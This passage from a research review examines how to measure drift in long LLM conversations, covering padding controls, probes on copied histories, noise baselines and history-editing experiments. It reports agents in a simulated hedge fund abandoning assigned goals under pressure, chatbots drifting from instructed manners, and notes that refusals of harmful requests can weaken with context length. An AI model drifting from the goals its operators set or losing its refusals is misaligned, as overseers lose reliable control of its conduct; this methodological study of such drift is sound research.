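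With two levels of each factor, the full design has 16 histories. At 570 answers per history, it requires 9,120 answers, and more if it is repeated with different conversations. A smaller option is to run the four basic histories first and add turn count or authorship only if length or banter has an effect.

### No padding is completely neutral

Every kind of padding keeps some properties of the conversation fixed and brings in others:

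| Padding | What it holds fixed | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One token, repeated | Number of tokens | An extreme pattern to continue |
| Whitespace | Number of tokens, with almost no meaning | A long blank unlike ordinary chats |
| Nonsense text | Number of tokens and some of their variety | Missing grammar, and perhaps a hint that something is broken |
| Real text, shuffled | Number of tokens and vocabulary | Broken grammar, with the topic still recognisable |
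| Unrelated real conversation | Length, turns, grammar and chat format | A new topic, a tone and more assistant replies to copy |
| Neutral replies in place of the assistant's own | The user's messages and the number of turns | An assistant that ignores what the user says |

If a model behaves oddly after 10,000 tokens of nonsense, the cause may be the length or the unfamiliar input. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) replaced the worked examples in a prompt with equally long random text to measure how much of the change in a model's internal activations came from length alone. Ovcharov acknowledges that random text also differs from real examples in its syntax, mix of tokens and predictability, so the control measures more than length.

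Hiding the padding from the model doesn't solve the problem. The masking that Du and colleagues used leaves a gap of thousands of empty positions, which would not have occurred in the model's training. Liu found that masked filler did far more damage than the same filler left visible, and argues that masking is therefore not a control for length.

A model can also imitate the padding, most obviously when the padding is repeated text. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, initially reported that an agent's persona drifted in a long context, then traced the effect to the padding, which was a single block of bureaucratic prose repeated over and over. With varied prose, the drift disappeared at lengths up to 150,000 tokens.

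Neutral replies carry the same risk. The "Acknowledged" replies that Li and colleagues used are also examples of a terse assistant. At the furniture shop, they might make the assistant more formal, which would seem to fix the drift even if the original replies hadn't caused it.

An unrelated real conversation is the most natural padding, but it is also the hardest to keep neutral because it has its own tone. For example, a polite discussion of bus timetables supports an instruction to be formal, while a chat between friends undermines it. Balanced content isn't necessarily neutral either. In *AMEL*, a history split evenly between "yes" and "no" verdicts shifted the next verdict more than a history of unrelated factual questions did.

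An experimenter can check whether the padding favours a chatty or a formal assistant by measuring its likelihood ratio for one against the other. A ratio close to 1 means it favours neither. Such padding may still be unfamiliar to the model, so it is safer to use several kinds as well. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) compared random tokens, unrelated fiction, Wikipedia articles on the task's subject and descriptions of other tasks, and put the padding either before or after the task. Both the kind of padding and its position affected the results. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) used a graded series of padding for a test of school mathematics: other problems with their solutions, other problems without solutions, and ordinary prose. If drift appears with whitespace but not with ordinary prose, length alone didn't cause it.

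Padding has faults, but it lets an experimenter ask the same question in a short context and a long one. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) avoids padding on the grounds that it adds artificial tokens, and uses texts at their natural length instead. But its short texts average about 1,000 tokens and come from one reading test, while its long texts average 95,000 and come from another, so a lower score on the long texts could simply mean that the second test is harder.

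### Asking the probe on a copy

The probe must not change the conversation that it measures. If the experimenter asks the shop's assistant about the oak table at turn 20 and leaves the answer in the chat, that answer is still in the assistant's context at turn 40. The assistant may then repeat its earlier opinion to be consistent, which would make the turn-40 result partly an effect of the first probe.

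Running each probe on a copy of the conversation, then discarding the copy, avoids this. Copying the text is enough for a plain chat, but an agent that edits files also needs a copy of those files, or the probe may lead it to alter the originals.

*ContextEcho* combines this method with a length control. At each checkpoint in a coding session, it sends the same probe to a copy of the real history and to a filler history with the same number of characters and the same arrangement of turns. The drift score is the filler's score minus the real history's, which removes any effect the two histories share, including any effect of length. Testing whether length has an effect also requires a short or empty history.

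### Repeated fresh runs as a baseline for noise

Any two sets of answers will differ somewhat, so an experiment needs to measure how much they differ without a conversation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) used three conditions for this. Condition A asked each question once. Condition B asked it and then sent four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail, with the full history in context. Condition C asked the original question five times, each time in a new conversation. Condition C measures noise, so the effect of the conversation is the change in B minus the change in C.

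| Model | Change in stated confidence, B | Change in stated confidence, C | B minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 points | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Only Claude's gap was statistically significant, and with 15 questions per model in each of B and C, even that is tentative.

Condition C was more useful for exposing a fault in another measure, calibration error, which is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For Gemini, it fell from 0.327 on the first fresh run to 0.005 on the second and stayed there. It also fell substantially for the other two models. Harshavardhan interprets this as a natural improvement with repetition, which the conversation in condition B prevented. But nothing carries over between independent runs, so a model cannot improve from one to the next, and their order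 should make no difference. A drop this large suggests a problem with the scoring or the procedure, which would make the calibration results for condition B just as doubtful.

Conditions B and C also differ in their prompts, not just their history. By the fifth turn, the prompt in condition B is a request for elaboration, while the prompt in condition C is still the original question. Asking the original question in a copy of the B conversation, then discarding that copy, would have fixed this. A padded version of equal length would have shown whether the model's own answers mattered.

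### Ordinary errors that add up

The fixed probe also avoids mistaking a greater number of chances to fail for drift. Many studies count a whole conversation or task as a failure if anything in it goes wrong, so longer tasks fail more often even if the model never changes. For example, if the shop's assistant doesn't drift and has a constant 2% chance of offering an opinion in each reply, the chance of at least one opinion in 40 replies is still 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%.

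Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a baseline for this compounding of errors. Their example is a coding agent that has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it starts fresh. Its expected success rate on the whole task is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the agent completes the task 10% of the time, only the gap between 41% and 10% needs further explanation.

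In general, let qᵢ be the chance of passing stage i from a prepared starting point at which all the earlier stages are complete. The expected success rate is the product of these chances, and the "horizon residual" compares it with the observed rate:

P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

For the four repairs, Γ = ln(0.41 / 0.10) = 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Zero means the agent does as well as its performance on the separate stages predicts, and a negative value means it does better, perhaps because it learns from feedback along the way.

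The residual Γ can also be split by stage. It is the sum of ln(qᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the chance of passing stage i in the full run, given success at all earlier stages. A term of 0.6 for the third repair would mean that the agent's success rate there fell from 80% to 44%. The term shows where the problem became visible, but an earlier edit may have caused it.

Peng and colleagues stress that the residual is not a causal measure. A long transcript, a damaged codebase and a forgotten goal could all produce the same 1.41. To test whether history is responsible, they suggest rerunning the task with the history reset or compressed and calculating a new expected rate for that version. The result also depends on how the experimenter divides the task into stages, and a prepared starting point can reveal information, such as where the bug is. If two reasonable divisions gave residuals with opposite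 signs, they would draw no firm conclusion. Small samples also make the residual imprecise. With 20 runs of each stage and 20 of the full task, a residual of 1.41 has a standard error of about 0.7.

### When shortening also removes information

A study can compare several context lengths without separating length from content. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models sequences of 2 to 32 operations, such as updates to account balances, and asked for the final result under three conditions. In the "natural" condition, the model received one operation per turn and saw the full history. The "compressed" condition used the same operations and turns, but the model saw only recent messages and a carried-over record of the current state. The "padded" condition delivered all the operations in a single turn.

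Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of success fell by 36% in the natural condition, 50% in the compressed one and 33% in the padded one. Mittal concludes that the number of operations, not the length of the context, causes the decline, because the decline was steeper when the context was shorter.

The compressed condition doesn't support that conclusion, because it removed information as well as text, including the model's own earlier working, as Mittal acknowledges. Losing that information could easily outweigh any benefit from a shorter context. The "padded" condition contained no padding in the sense used here. It changed the number of turns and removed the intermediate replies, so its similar rate of decline is some evidence that the number of turns isn't responsible. No condition added irrelevant text while keeping the operations the same. The natural condition can't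 separate the effect of length from the effect of more operations, because every extra operation also made the history longer.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) came closer to the design that Mittal's question needs. Models had to process many simple items at once, for example by counting the positive reviews in a list. All the models could classify every item correctly when it was presented alone. The researchers varied the number of items, and separately lengthened each item with neutral sentences. Both changes were associated with worse performance, but the number of items had the stronger effect. This supports Mittal's conclusion better than Mittal's own comparison does, although the added sentences were repetitive and may have had an effect of their own.

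## Experiments that replace the conversation with irrelevant text

Most padding experiments have measured accuracy, as Du and colleagues did. A few have measured drift in an agent's goals or a chatbot's manner. When irrelevant text replaces the conversation, this drift should persist if context length causes it and disappear if the conversation's content does.

### A fund manager with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal in a simulated stock market. The system prompt made the model a portfolio manager at a fictional hedge fund and gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each time step, representing one quarter, the agent received a budget, news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, then used tools to look up emissions and trade stocks. It could not pursue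 low emissions and high profits at once, because the polluting companies had much better forecasts.

In some runs, emails from unhappy investors and news of rivals' success pushed the agent towards the other goal without instructing it to switch. In others, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profits until the fund had $5 billion under management, then to care only about emissions and sell its polluting stocks. The profit phase lasted 2 to 64 quarters, or about 3,000 to 91,000 tokens, and the researchers scored the agent on the ten quarters that followed. The hardest condition combined the change of goal with the pressure from emails and news.

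They measured two kinds of drift:

drift through action = φ_b − φ_e

drift through inaction = ψ_e − ψ_b

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent spends on stocks that fit its assigned goal, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio still in stocks that fit the competing goal. The subscript e marks the test run, and b marks a baseline run with no pressure and no switch. If an agent spends 80% of its budget on clean stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, its action score is 0.2. The researchers set negative results to zero before averaging over 20 pairs of runs, so random variation alone would produce a small positive score.

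The four models, all from 2024, each drifted in some conditions. When the system prompt simply stated a goal of maximising profits, pressure to cut emissions led to action scores of 0.51 to 0.93. With the goals reversed, the scores were 0.25 to 0.37. A few emphatic sentences in the system prompt, including "your one and only goal is to maximize profits", almost eliminated this drift.

The same emphasis was not enough when the agent had to switch goals. Drift grew with the length of the profit phase, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Failing to sell old stocks was a more common error than buying new ones of the wrong kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an action score of zero in all 240 runs. It could still recite both phases and the $5 billion threshold when asked for its goal after more than 100,000 tokens.

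The learning explanation fits this contrast well. Under pressure alone, an agent that starts well builds up a history full of examples of following its goal. After a long profit phase, the history is full of examples of buying for profit, and the agent has to break the pattern. But an agent had to check the fund's total with a tool to find out that the profit phase was over, and one that didn't check would keep buying for profit even though its goal hadn't changed. For each model and phase length, all 20 runs also continued from a single recorded profit phase, so the averages are little guide to how results would vary between histories.

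### One repeated token, then random strings

To test length alone, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single user message that repeated one token until it was as long as the original text, then applied the pressure as before. The scores were much lower than with the original text, although they should have stayed about the same if distance from the system prompt caused the drift. They also rose only slightly with length, up to 32 quarters' worth of text (about 39,000 tokens). The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score.

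This is good evidence against the simplest form of degradation, but the replacement also reduced the number of turns, because one message took the place of dozens of messages and tool calls. If distribution shift causes drift, the reduction in turns could explain the improvement. The repeated token may also get very low attention scores, in which case 39,000 copies of it would take less attention from the system prompt than 39,000 tokens of trading would.

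In another version, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages and the number of turns but replaced everything the agent had written, its tool calls and their results with a sentence made of random strings. An agent that copies its earlier replies would now write gibberish, while one that follows the system prompt would trade normally. Drift increased with the number of gibberish replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected. The researchers take this as a sign that copying matters more than distance, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

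A high score in this version may not reflect a change of goal. The action score counts unspent budget as drift, so an agent that writes gibberish and buys nothing scores as badly as one that puts all its money into oil. The agent may have stopped formatting tool calls correctly because its history no longer contains any correct ones. That would still be self-conditioning, but it would be little help in explaining how an agent comes to prefer profits.

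The researchers also swapped histories between agents. GPT-4o mini drifted less at every phase length when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase than when it continued from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had action scores above zero for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's profit phase. Sonnet's record of 32 quarters was about 39,000 tokens long and GPT-4o mini's was about 30,000, so GPT-4o mini drifted less with the longer history. Most of these differences were not individually significant, and a large gap between the two models remained whichever history they continued from.

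### Real coding sessions compared with nonsense

*ContextEcho* measures a chatbot's manner instead of its goals. Twenty-nine people donated 57 sessions of 28 to 2,484 user turns with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. To compare models, the researchers took one session of 1,242 user turns and cut it at 12 points. They gave 23 models from ten organisations either real text from the session or nonsense filler of matching length, similar to lorem ipsum.

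The probes came next, mainly five questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that denied having preferences got 3, and one that picked Python without hedging got 0. The drift gap is the average score after nonsense minus the average score after the real session.

| Model | Score after nonsense | Score after real session | Drift gap |
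|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Neither a model's developer nor its use of extended reasoning predicted the size of the gap. On factual questions, such as 7 times 8, the gap was zero in 21 of the 22 models tested, so the real session had not made answers worse in general.

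A small gap can mean different things. Llama 3.3 kept denying that it had preferences after both kinds of text, while Claude Opus 4.1 expressed preferences after both, which left it little room to drift further. A Claude model wrote the conversation, so for most of the models the test measures the influence of another model's replies. The effect of their own replies would need separate measurement.

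A closer look at the start of the session showed that drift appeared very early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one message, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after 5 messages and a gap of 0.68 after 25. The first message in a coding session normally comes from the user, so Sonnet 4.5 can't have drifted by copying an assistant's replies, though Sonnet 4.6 could have.

The researchers then followed Claude Sonnet 5 through all 57 sessions. The average gap was 0.165, and it declined slightly as the sessions went on. The model normally read a window of about 30,000 characters rather than the whole session, so the text before a late probe was no longer than the text before most earlier ones. This makes the result weaker evidence against length as the cause. But there was also almost no change from start to finish in a repeat with untruncated histories (0.01 points, with a 95%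 interval of −0.17 to 0.18).

### Why an unrelated session has the same effect

Two further controls gave the oddest result. Shuffling the original session, or replacing it with a real session from elsewhere, shifted the answers about as much as the original did. The differences of 0.018 and 0.013 points were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Length alone can't explain this, since nonsense of the same length had less effect. The model also can't have been learning anything specific to the session, such as the user's preferences or the project's history, because a stranger's session would not contain it.

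The model could still be learning in context from the general kind of conversation it is in. Any real session is evidence that the model is in the middle of a working relationship, where a colleague might well have a favourite programming language. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio would depend on the kind of conversation, so a shuffled or unrelated session would have nearly the same ratio as the original. A few messages could be enough to identify the kind of conversation, which would also explain the early onset of drift. The conversation does not have to involve coding, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.37 after a manuscript-writing session and 0.62 after a document-work session, compared with 0.63 after the main coding session.

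Imitation of surface patterns would produce the same result if the assistants in all these sessions write alike. Claude Code sessions caused about twice as much drift as Codex CLI sessions in the same model, as one would expect if the earlier assistant's style mattered. But the two sets of sessions had different users and projects, so the difference may have another cause. A long session with an unusually stiff and impersonal assistant would be a better test. The model should become stiffer if it copies style, but should drift anyway if it infers only that it is in a work setting.

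Some evidence suggests that the nonsense itself also caused drift. Real sessions lowered the score by 0.200 points compared with nonsense, and by 0.684 points compared with no earlier text. If the two figures are comparable, nonsense alone lowered the score by about 0.48 points, more than twice the additional effect of real content. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, and uses the two figures only to show that the drift persists with either baseline.

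Degradation is an unlikely cause of that 0.48-point drop. The tendency to deny having preferences comes from training, so there is no instruction at the start of the context for the model to lose track of. Distribution shift is more plausible, because pages of lorem ipsum arranged as a chat are unlike almost anything in a model's post-training data. Testing a shorter block of nonsense would help show whether the length or the strangeness is responsible. The probe's wording may also contribute, since it includes a request to set the coding task aside when there has been no task.

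### Summaries, reminders and placebos

When a coding session outgrows the context window, the software replaces older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. If the details of the conversation sustain the drift, compaction should reduce it. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, within the ±0.08 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no change.

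This fits the idea that the model responds to the kind of conversation, because a summary of a coding session still shows that it is a coding session. But in the main session, a summary could also have reset the drift, and the drift could have returned before the later measurement. The researchers took that measurement 100 messages after each compaction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had needed at most 25 messages to drift at the start of the session.

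The researchers also tried inserting a reminder, which they call an anchor, once between the session and the probe. It is a four-message exchange of about 78 tokens. The user tells the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, and the model acknowledges this. The user then asks for one-line commands with no preamble, and the model gives an example. Placebo versions used the same four-message form but asked for something unrelated, such as bare unit conversions.

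| Text inserted before the probe | Average score, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions, stated before the session and again before the probe | 2.99 |

The placebos raised the score by 0.36 to 0.62 points without mentioning preferences. A short, disciplined exchange seems to make the model more formal in general, which suggests that recent messages influence its manner even when they aren't about it. The anchor's larger effect is less informative because the anchor nearly specifies the answer to the probe. The anchor also raised Claude Opus 4.1's score to 2.77, far above its 0.88 after nonsense, so it did much more than undo the effect of the session.

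The anchor's effect on stated preferences was still near its maximum after 50 to 120 further assistant messages, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded towards the control. If instructions generally lost their influence with distance, the anchor's effect on preferences should have faded too. Its effect on output formats did fade. Claude Sonnet 5 followed formats such as strict JSON 95% of the time immediately after the anchor, but 85% of the time after another 100 messages, close to the 82% without any anchor. The unit-conversion placebo initially worked equally well on formats, and its effect also faded. How long an instruction remains effective therefore depends partly on the behaviour it specifies.

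### How far to trust the scores

Language models assigned all these scores, and the judges disagreed. When five judges scored Claude Sonnet 5's answers across the 57 sessions, the average gap ranged from 0.166 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge to −0.116 with a GPT model. By the GPT judge's scores, real sessions made the model slightly less inclined to express preferences. The five judges' consensus gap was 0.037, about 1% of the scale.

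This weakens the comparison with unrelated sessions in the same corpus study. If Claude Sonnet 5 barely drifted, it isn't surprising that different real sessions had similar effects. The controls would be more convincing in a model with a large and undisputed gap.

Results from other models are firmer evidence that the drift is real. All five judges agreed that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The open model Qwen3-32B had a positive gap in all 57 sessions, averaging 0.469. Response length was one of the measures that needed no judge. When asked for a single command with no preamble, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically wrote 6.8 times as much after the main session as after nonsense.

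Small samples caused some of the disagreements between judges. With five answers for each kind of history, the GPT-5 judge gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a gap of −0.20, while the Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge gave it 0.80. With 125 answers for each kind, the gaps were 0.82 and 0.90, respectively.

In the September 2026 tests on ten sessions, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Claude Opus 5 drifted in all ten sessions, and its gap is several times the spread between the judges in the corpus study.

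### Adding turns but nothing new

In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) lengthened conversations with ordinary chat turns instead of nonsense. They took 999 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a standard test of factual knowledge, and asked three small open models each one alone or at the end of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns contained procedural confirmations, talk about related topics, talk about invented terms, or attempts to steer the model towards the wrong answer. The models could also answer "I don't know".

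With procedural confirmations, the closest of these to neutral padding, the ratio of correct to wrong answers rose for all three models as the conversation got longer. Misleading turns had the opposite effect only on Qwen2.5-7B, which became less accurate with length and less likely to answer "I don't know". So the effect of length depended on the content of the turns, and length was not harmful in itself.

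The improvements may partly reflect practice with the format. With no earlier conversation, DeepSeek-LLM-7B answered 14% of questions correctly and 44% wrongly, and most of its other responses were some form of "I don't know". Guessing would have done far better on these yes-or-no questions, which suggests that the model had trouble with the task set-up as well as the facts.

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) matched the number of turns more directly. They studied requests that a user revises during the conversation, for example by changing or withdrawing a requirement. In the control, the user stated the final request in the first message and then confirmed in each later turn that nothing had changed. Both conversations had the same number of turns, and the user's messages had similar total lengths, about 13,000 and 15,000 characters.

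On 125 tasks, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.778 when it received the final request in a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 when the user kept revising the request. The extra turns therefore accounted for 0.044 of the 0.309 points lost, or about 14%, and the revisions accounted for the rest.

Even that 14% came entirely from 21 school mathematics problems, on which the score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 in the control and was also 0.667 with revisions. On the other 104 tasks, the combined score did not fall in the control. Zhang and colleagues attribute the mathematics result to the model committing to an answer too early, which would be an effect of its own replies.

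The control may be easier than a typical long conversation, though. The model gets the whole request at once and can answer it immediately, so by the last turn its history may contain a correct answer to copy. Each confirmation also signals that the original request still stands, so these messages are not neutral, like the supporting turns in the furniture shop. Refusals of harmful requests may be more sensitive to length, since some research has found that they can weaken more with the context's length than with its harmful content.

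In the longest test of this kind, irrelevant text appeared to do no harm. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules to remember, such as a project's codename. Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of it contradicting the facts, and the model had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the facts. GPT-4o still had all 12 right at turn 142, where the researchers stopped for lack of time, and DeepSeek had all 12 right at turn 200. When the user tried to change the codename, GPT-4o pointed out the original and asked for clarification.

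However, GPT-4o often restated the facts word for word, and both models kept them in their summaries. At turn 142, a model could copy the codename from its reply at turn 141 without using the original message. The facts might even have survived if that message had dropped out of the context window. 200 user messages averaging 600 words come to about 160,000 tokens, and Ma and Liu only assumed that DeepSeek's context window was large enough. To find out whether the original instruction's influence had faded, they needed to keep the facts out of the model's replies until a final probe.

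## Experiments that edit the history and keep its length

History editing changes less of a conversation than padding, which replaces all of its content. The experimenter rewrites chosen messages, keeps the conversation's length and layout the same, and measures the next response. If the responses to two equally long histories differ, length can't be the reason.

### A running sum with planted mistakes

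Sinha and colleagues used a task with easy steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the user sends one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If "apple" is 14 and "chair" is −30, and the user sends "apple" first and "chair" second, the correct replies are 14 and then −16.

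The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first total right almost every time, but within 15 turns the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the failures were not just a small, constant risk of error adding up over many turns. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

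To find the cause, the researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, as totals in the usual format. They made a chosen share of the totals wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no wrong totals in the history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, and it fell further as the share of wrong totals rose.

This design measures two effects at once. Let A(1) be the accuracy at the first turn, and A(100, e) the accuracy at turn 100 after a history in which a share e of the answers is wrong:

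loss after a correct history = A(1) − A(100, 0)

loss from self-conditioning = A(100, 0) − A(100, e)

Suppose a model scores 99% at turn 1. At turn 100, it scores 90% after a perfect history and 65% after a history with a quarter of its totals wrong. Accuracy falls 9 points with the perfect history, and the wrong totals lower it by another 25. A curve of accuracy against turns would combine the two losses into a single decline.

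The second loss is good evidence of self-conditioning, because the histories differ only in their mistakes. The first could come from degradation, distribution shift or both, because it includes the effects of everything else that changes between turns 1 and 100. It may also understate degradation, since the 99 correct examples in a perfect history should help a model that learns from its context.

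Larger models lost less accuracy after a correct history, and Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters, lost almost none. Wrong answers in the history still lowered these three models' accuracy, and Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning increased with size. They suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a text, including a text full of errors. This fits the learning explanation's prediction that better in-context learners drift more.

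The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at the task rather than for continuing the text in a likely way. Another is that the software drops earlier reasoning from the history, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same benefit.

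The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures of AI agents. It looked to them like the cause of about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These figures are much weaker evidence, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be failing again for the same reason as the first time rather than copying its history.

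### One complete request or several pieces

A running sum is unlike most conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* uses more ordinary requests, such as writing a function or solving a word problem, and gives them to the model either whole or in pieces. In one example, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

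Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score was 90% when models received the complete request at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. The study also tested a version that listed all the pieces in a single message, to check whether the rewording had lost information. Scores dropped even in two-turn conversations, which are far too short for context length to be a plausible cause. Models often made assumptions about missing details. Their best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew a lot, which would be expected if a wrong early guess could affect the rest of the conversation.

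When a user gives a request gradually, the information comes later, the conversation has more turns, and the history contains the model's premature answers. Measuring the effect of those answers alone requires editing them.

### Replacing the assistant's replies

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues ran that experiment on the same tasks with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages and replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again.

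Removing the earlier replies raised the average score over 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041). Splitting the request had lowered the five models' scores by between 0.137 and 0.224, so on average the removal recovered only a small part of the loss.

The average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149 without its earlier replies. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. We should expect these mixed results if earlier replies contain useful work, such as a half-written correct program, as well as mistakes.

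On the 264 conversations that had all three versions, the short replacements raised the average score by 0.069, and the length-matched ones, which repeat "Acknowledged", raised it by 0.068. Shortening the history therefore had no measurable benefit beyond that of removing what the replies said.

They then edited one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse when given the request in pieces than when given it whole. After each edit, the model rewrote all its later replies to the same user messages. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit raised the final score. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of single edits raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it.

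Chance probably inflates the 63.7%. The researchers had selected conversations that went badly, so some would have gone better on a second attempt even without an edit, and each conversation got about six attempts. Rerunning the conversations unedited would show how many improve by chance. A partial check suggests that many of the large effects are real. When the researchers repeated 60 edits with large effects twice more, 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

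The effect of editing a reply had almost no relation to how far back the reply was. If replies lost influence with distance, editing recent ones should have had a larger effect. However, an early edit also changes all the replies after it, which could make up for any such loss.

### Were these conversations long enough to test length?

We can conclude little about long conversations from the close match between 0.069 and 0.068. Li and colleagues capped each reply at 1,000 tokens, and the length-matched conversations had fewer than five replaced replies on average, so the replacements restored at most about 5,000 tokens per conversation on average, and probably far fewer. Du and colleagues found their large losses with 30,000 tokens of filler, and a long coding session can be many times longer.

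Even at this size, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of length, because the 95% interval for the difference between the short and the length-matched replacements runs from −0.039 to 0.035. The repeated word may also be easier to ignore than ordinary text of the same length, which would make it a weak test of dilution.

The running-sum task has a similar limit, because each of its hundred turns is only a word and a number. The largest models' near-perfect accuracy after a correct history shows that they can handle many short turns, but it doesn't show how accurate they would be after a hundred long ones.

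### Leaving replies out of real chats

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested how removing the assistant's earlier messages affects a model's answers in real conversations. They had four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer each user message in chats from two public collections, with different amounts of history. GPT-5 then compared each model's answer with the same model's answer after the full history.

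| History given to the model | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| All user messages, with each assistant reply cut to a one-sentence summary | Often better |
| Only the previous user message and its reply | Often about as good |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Slightly lower quality, equally on topic |
| No history | Much worse |

One reason is that many messages in a chat don't depend on what came before. The researchers classified 36.4% of user messages as self-contained. Another is what they call context pollution, when errors or habits from earlier replies carry over into later ones. In one chat, a user received code for a data-plotting method called UMAP, then asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model copied a setting from the UMAP code that didn't belong in the new program, but it wrote correct code when the earlier reply was left out of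 its context.

That example shows a harmful effect of content, but the overall comparison doesn't separate content from length, because leaving out replies also shortens the context. The summaries and the single previous exchange used roughly an eighth of the full context. Huang and colleagues also took most of the histories from the original chats, so another model had usually written the replies in them. In a further test, where the models continued from their own replies, leaving those replies out often didn't lower quality.

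These chats show the limits of studies in which every turn matters. If over a third of messages need no history, a model can answer many late questions well even after losing track of the conversation. Answer quality is therefore a poor measure of drift. The furniture shop's assistant could give an excellent answer about delivery times while ignoring the instruction to be formal.

### Eighty rounds with a cleaner record

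In repeated games, editing the history can change a model's choices even more. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with the last 0 to 80 rounds visible. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or higher in the other 10. A longer record also lowered cooperation in *COOPSHIFT*, which lacked the length control that Liu and colleagues added.

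One experiment used a two-player trust game in which each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. A player who betrays a cooperative partner gets 20. The prompt always listed 80 past rounds. In the edited version, only the 2 most recent rounds were real, and the other 78 were invented records of both players cooperating.

| Model | 2 real rounds visible | 80 real rounds visible | 78 cooperative records and 2 real rounds |
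|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
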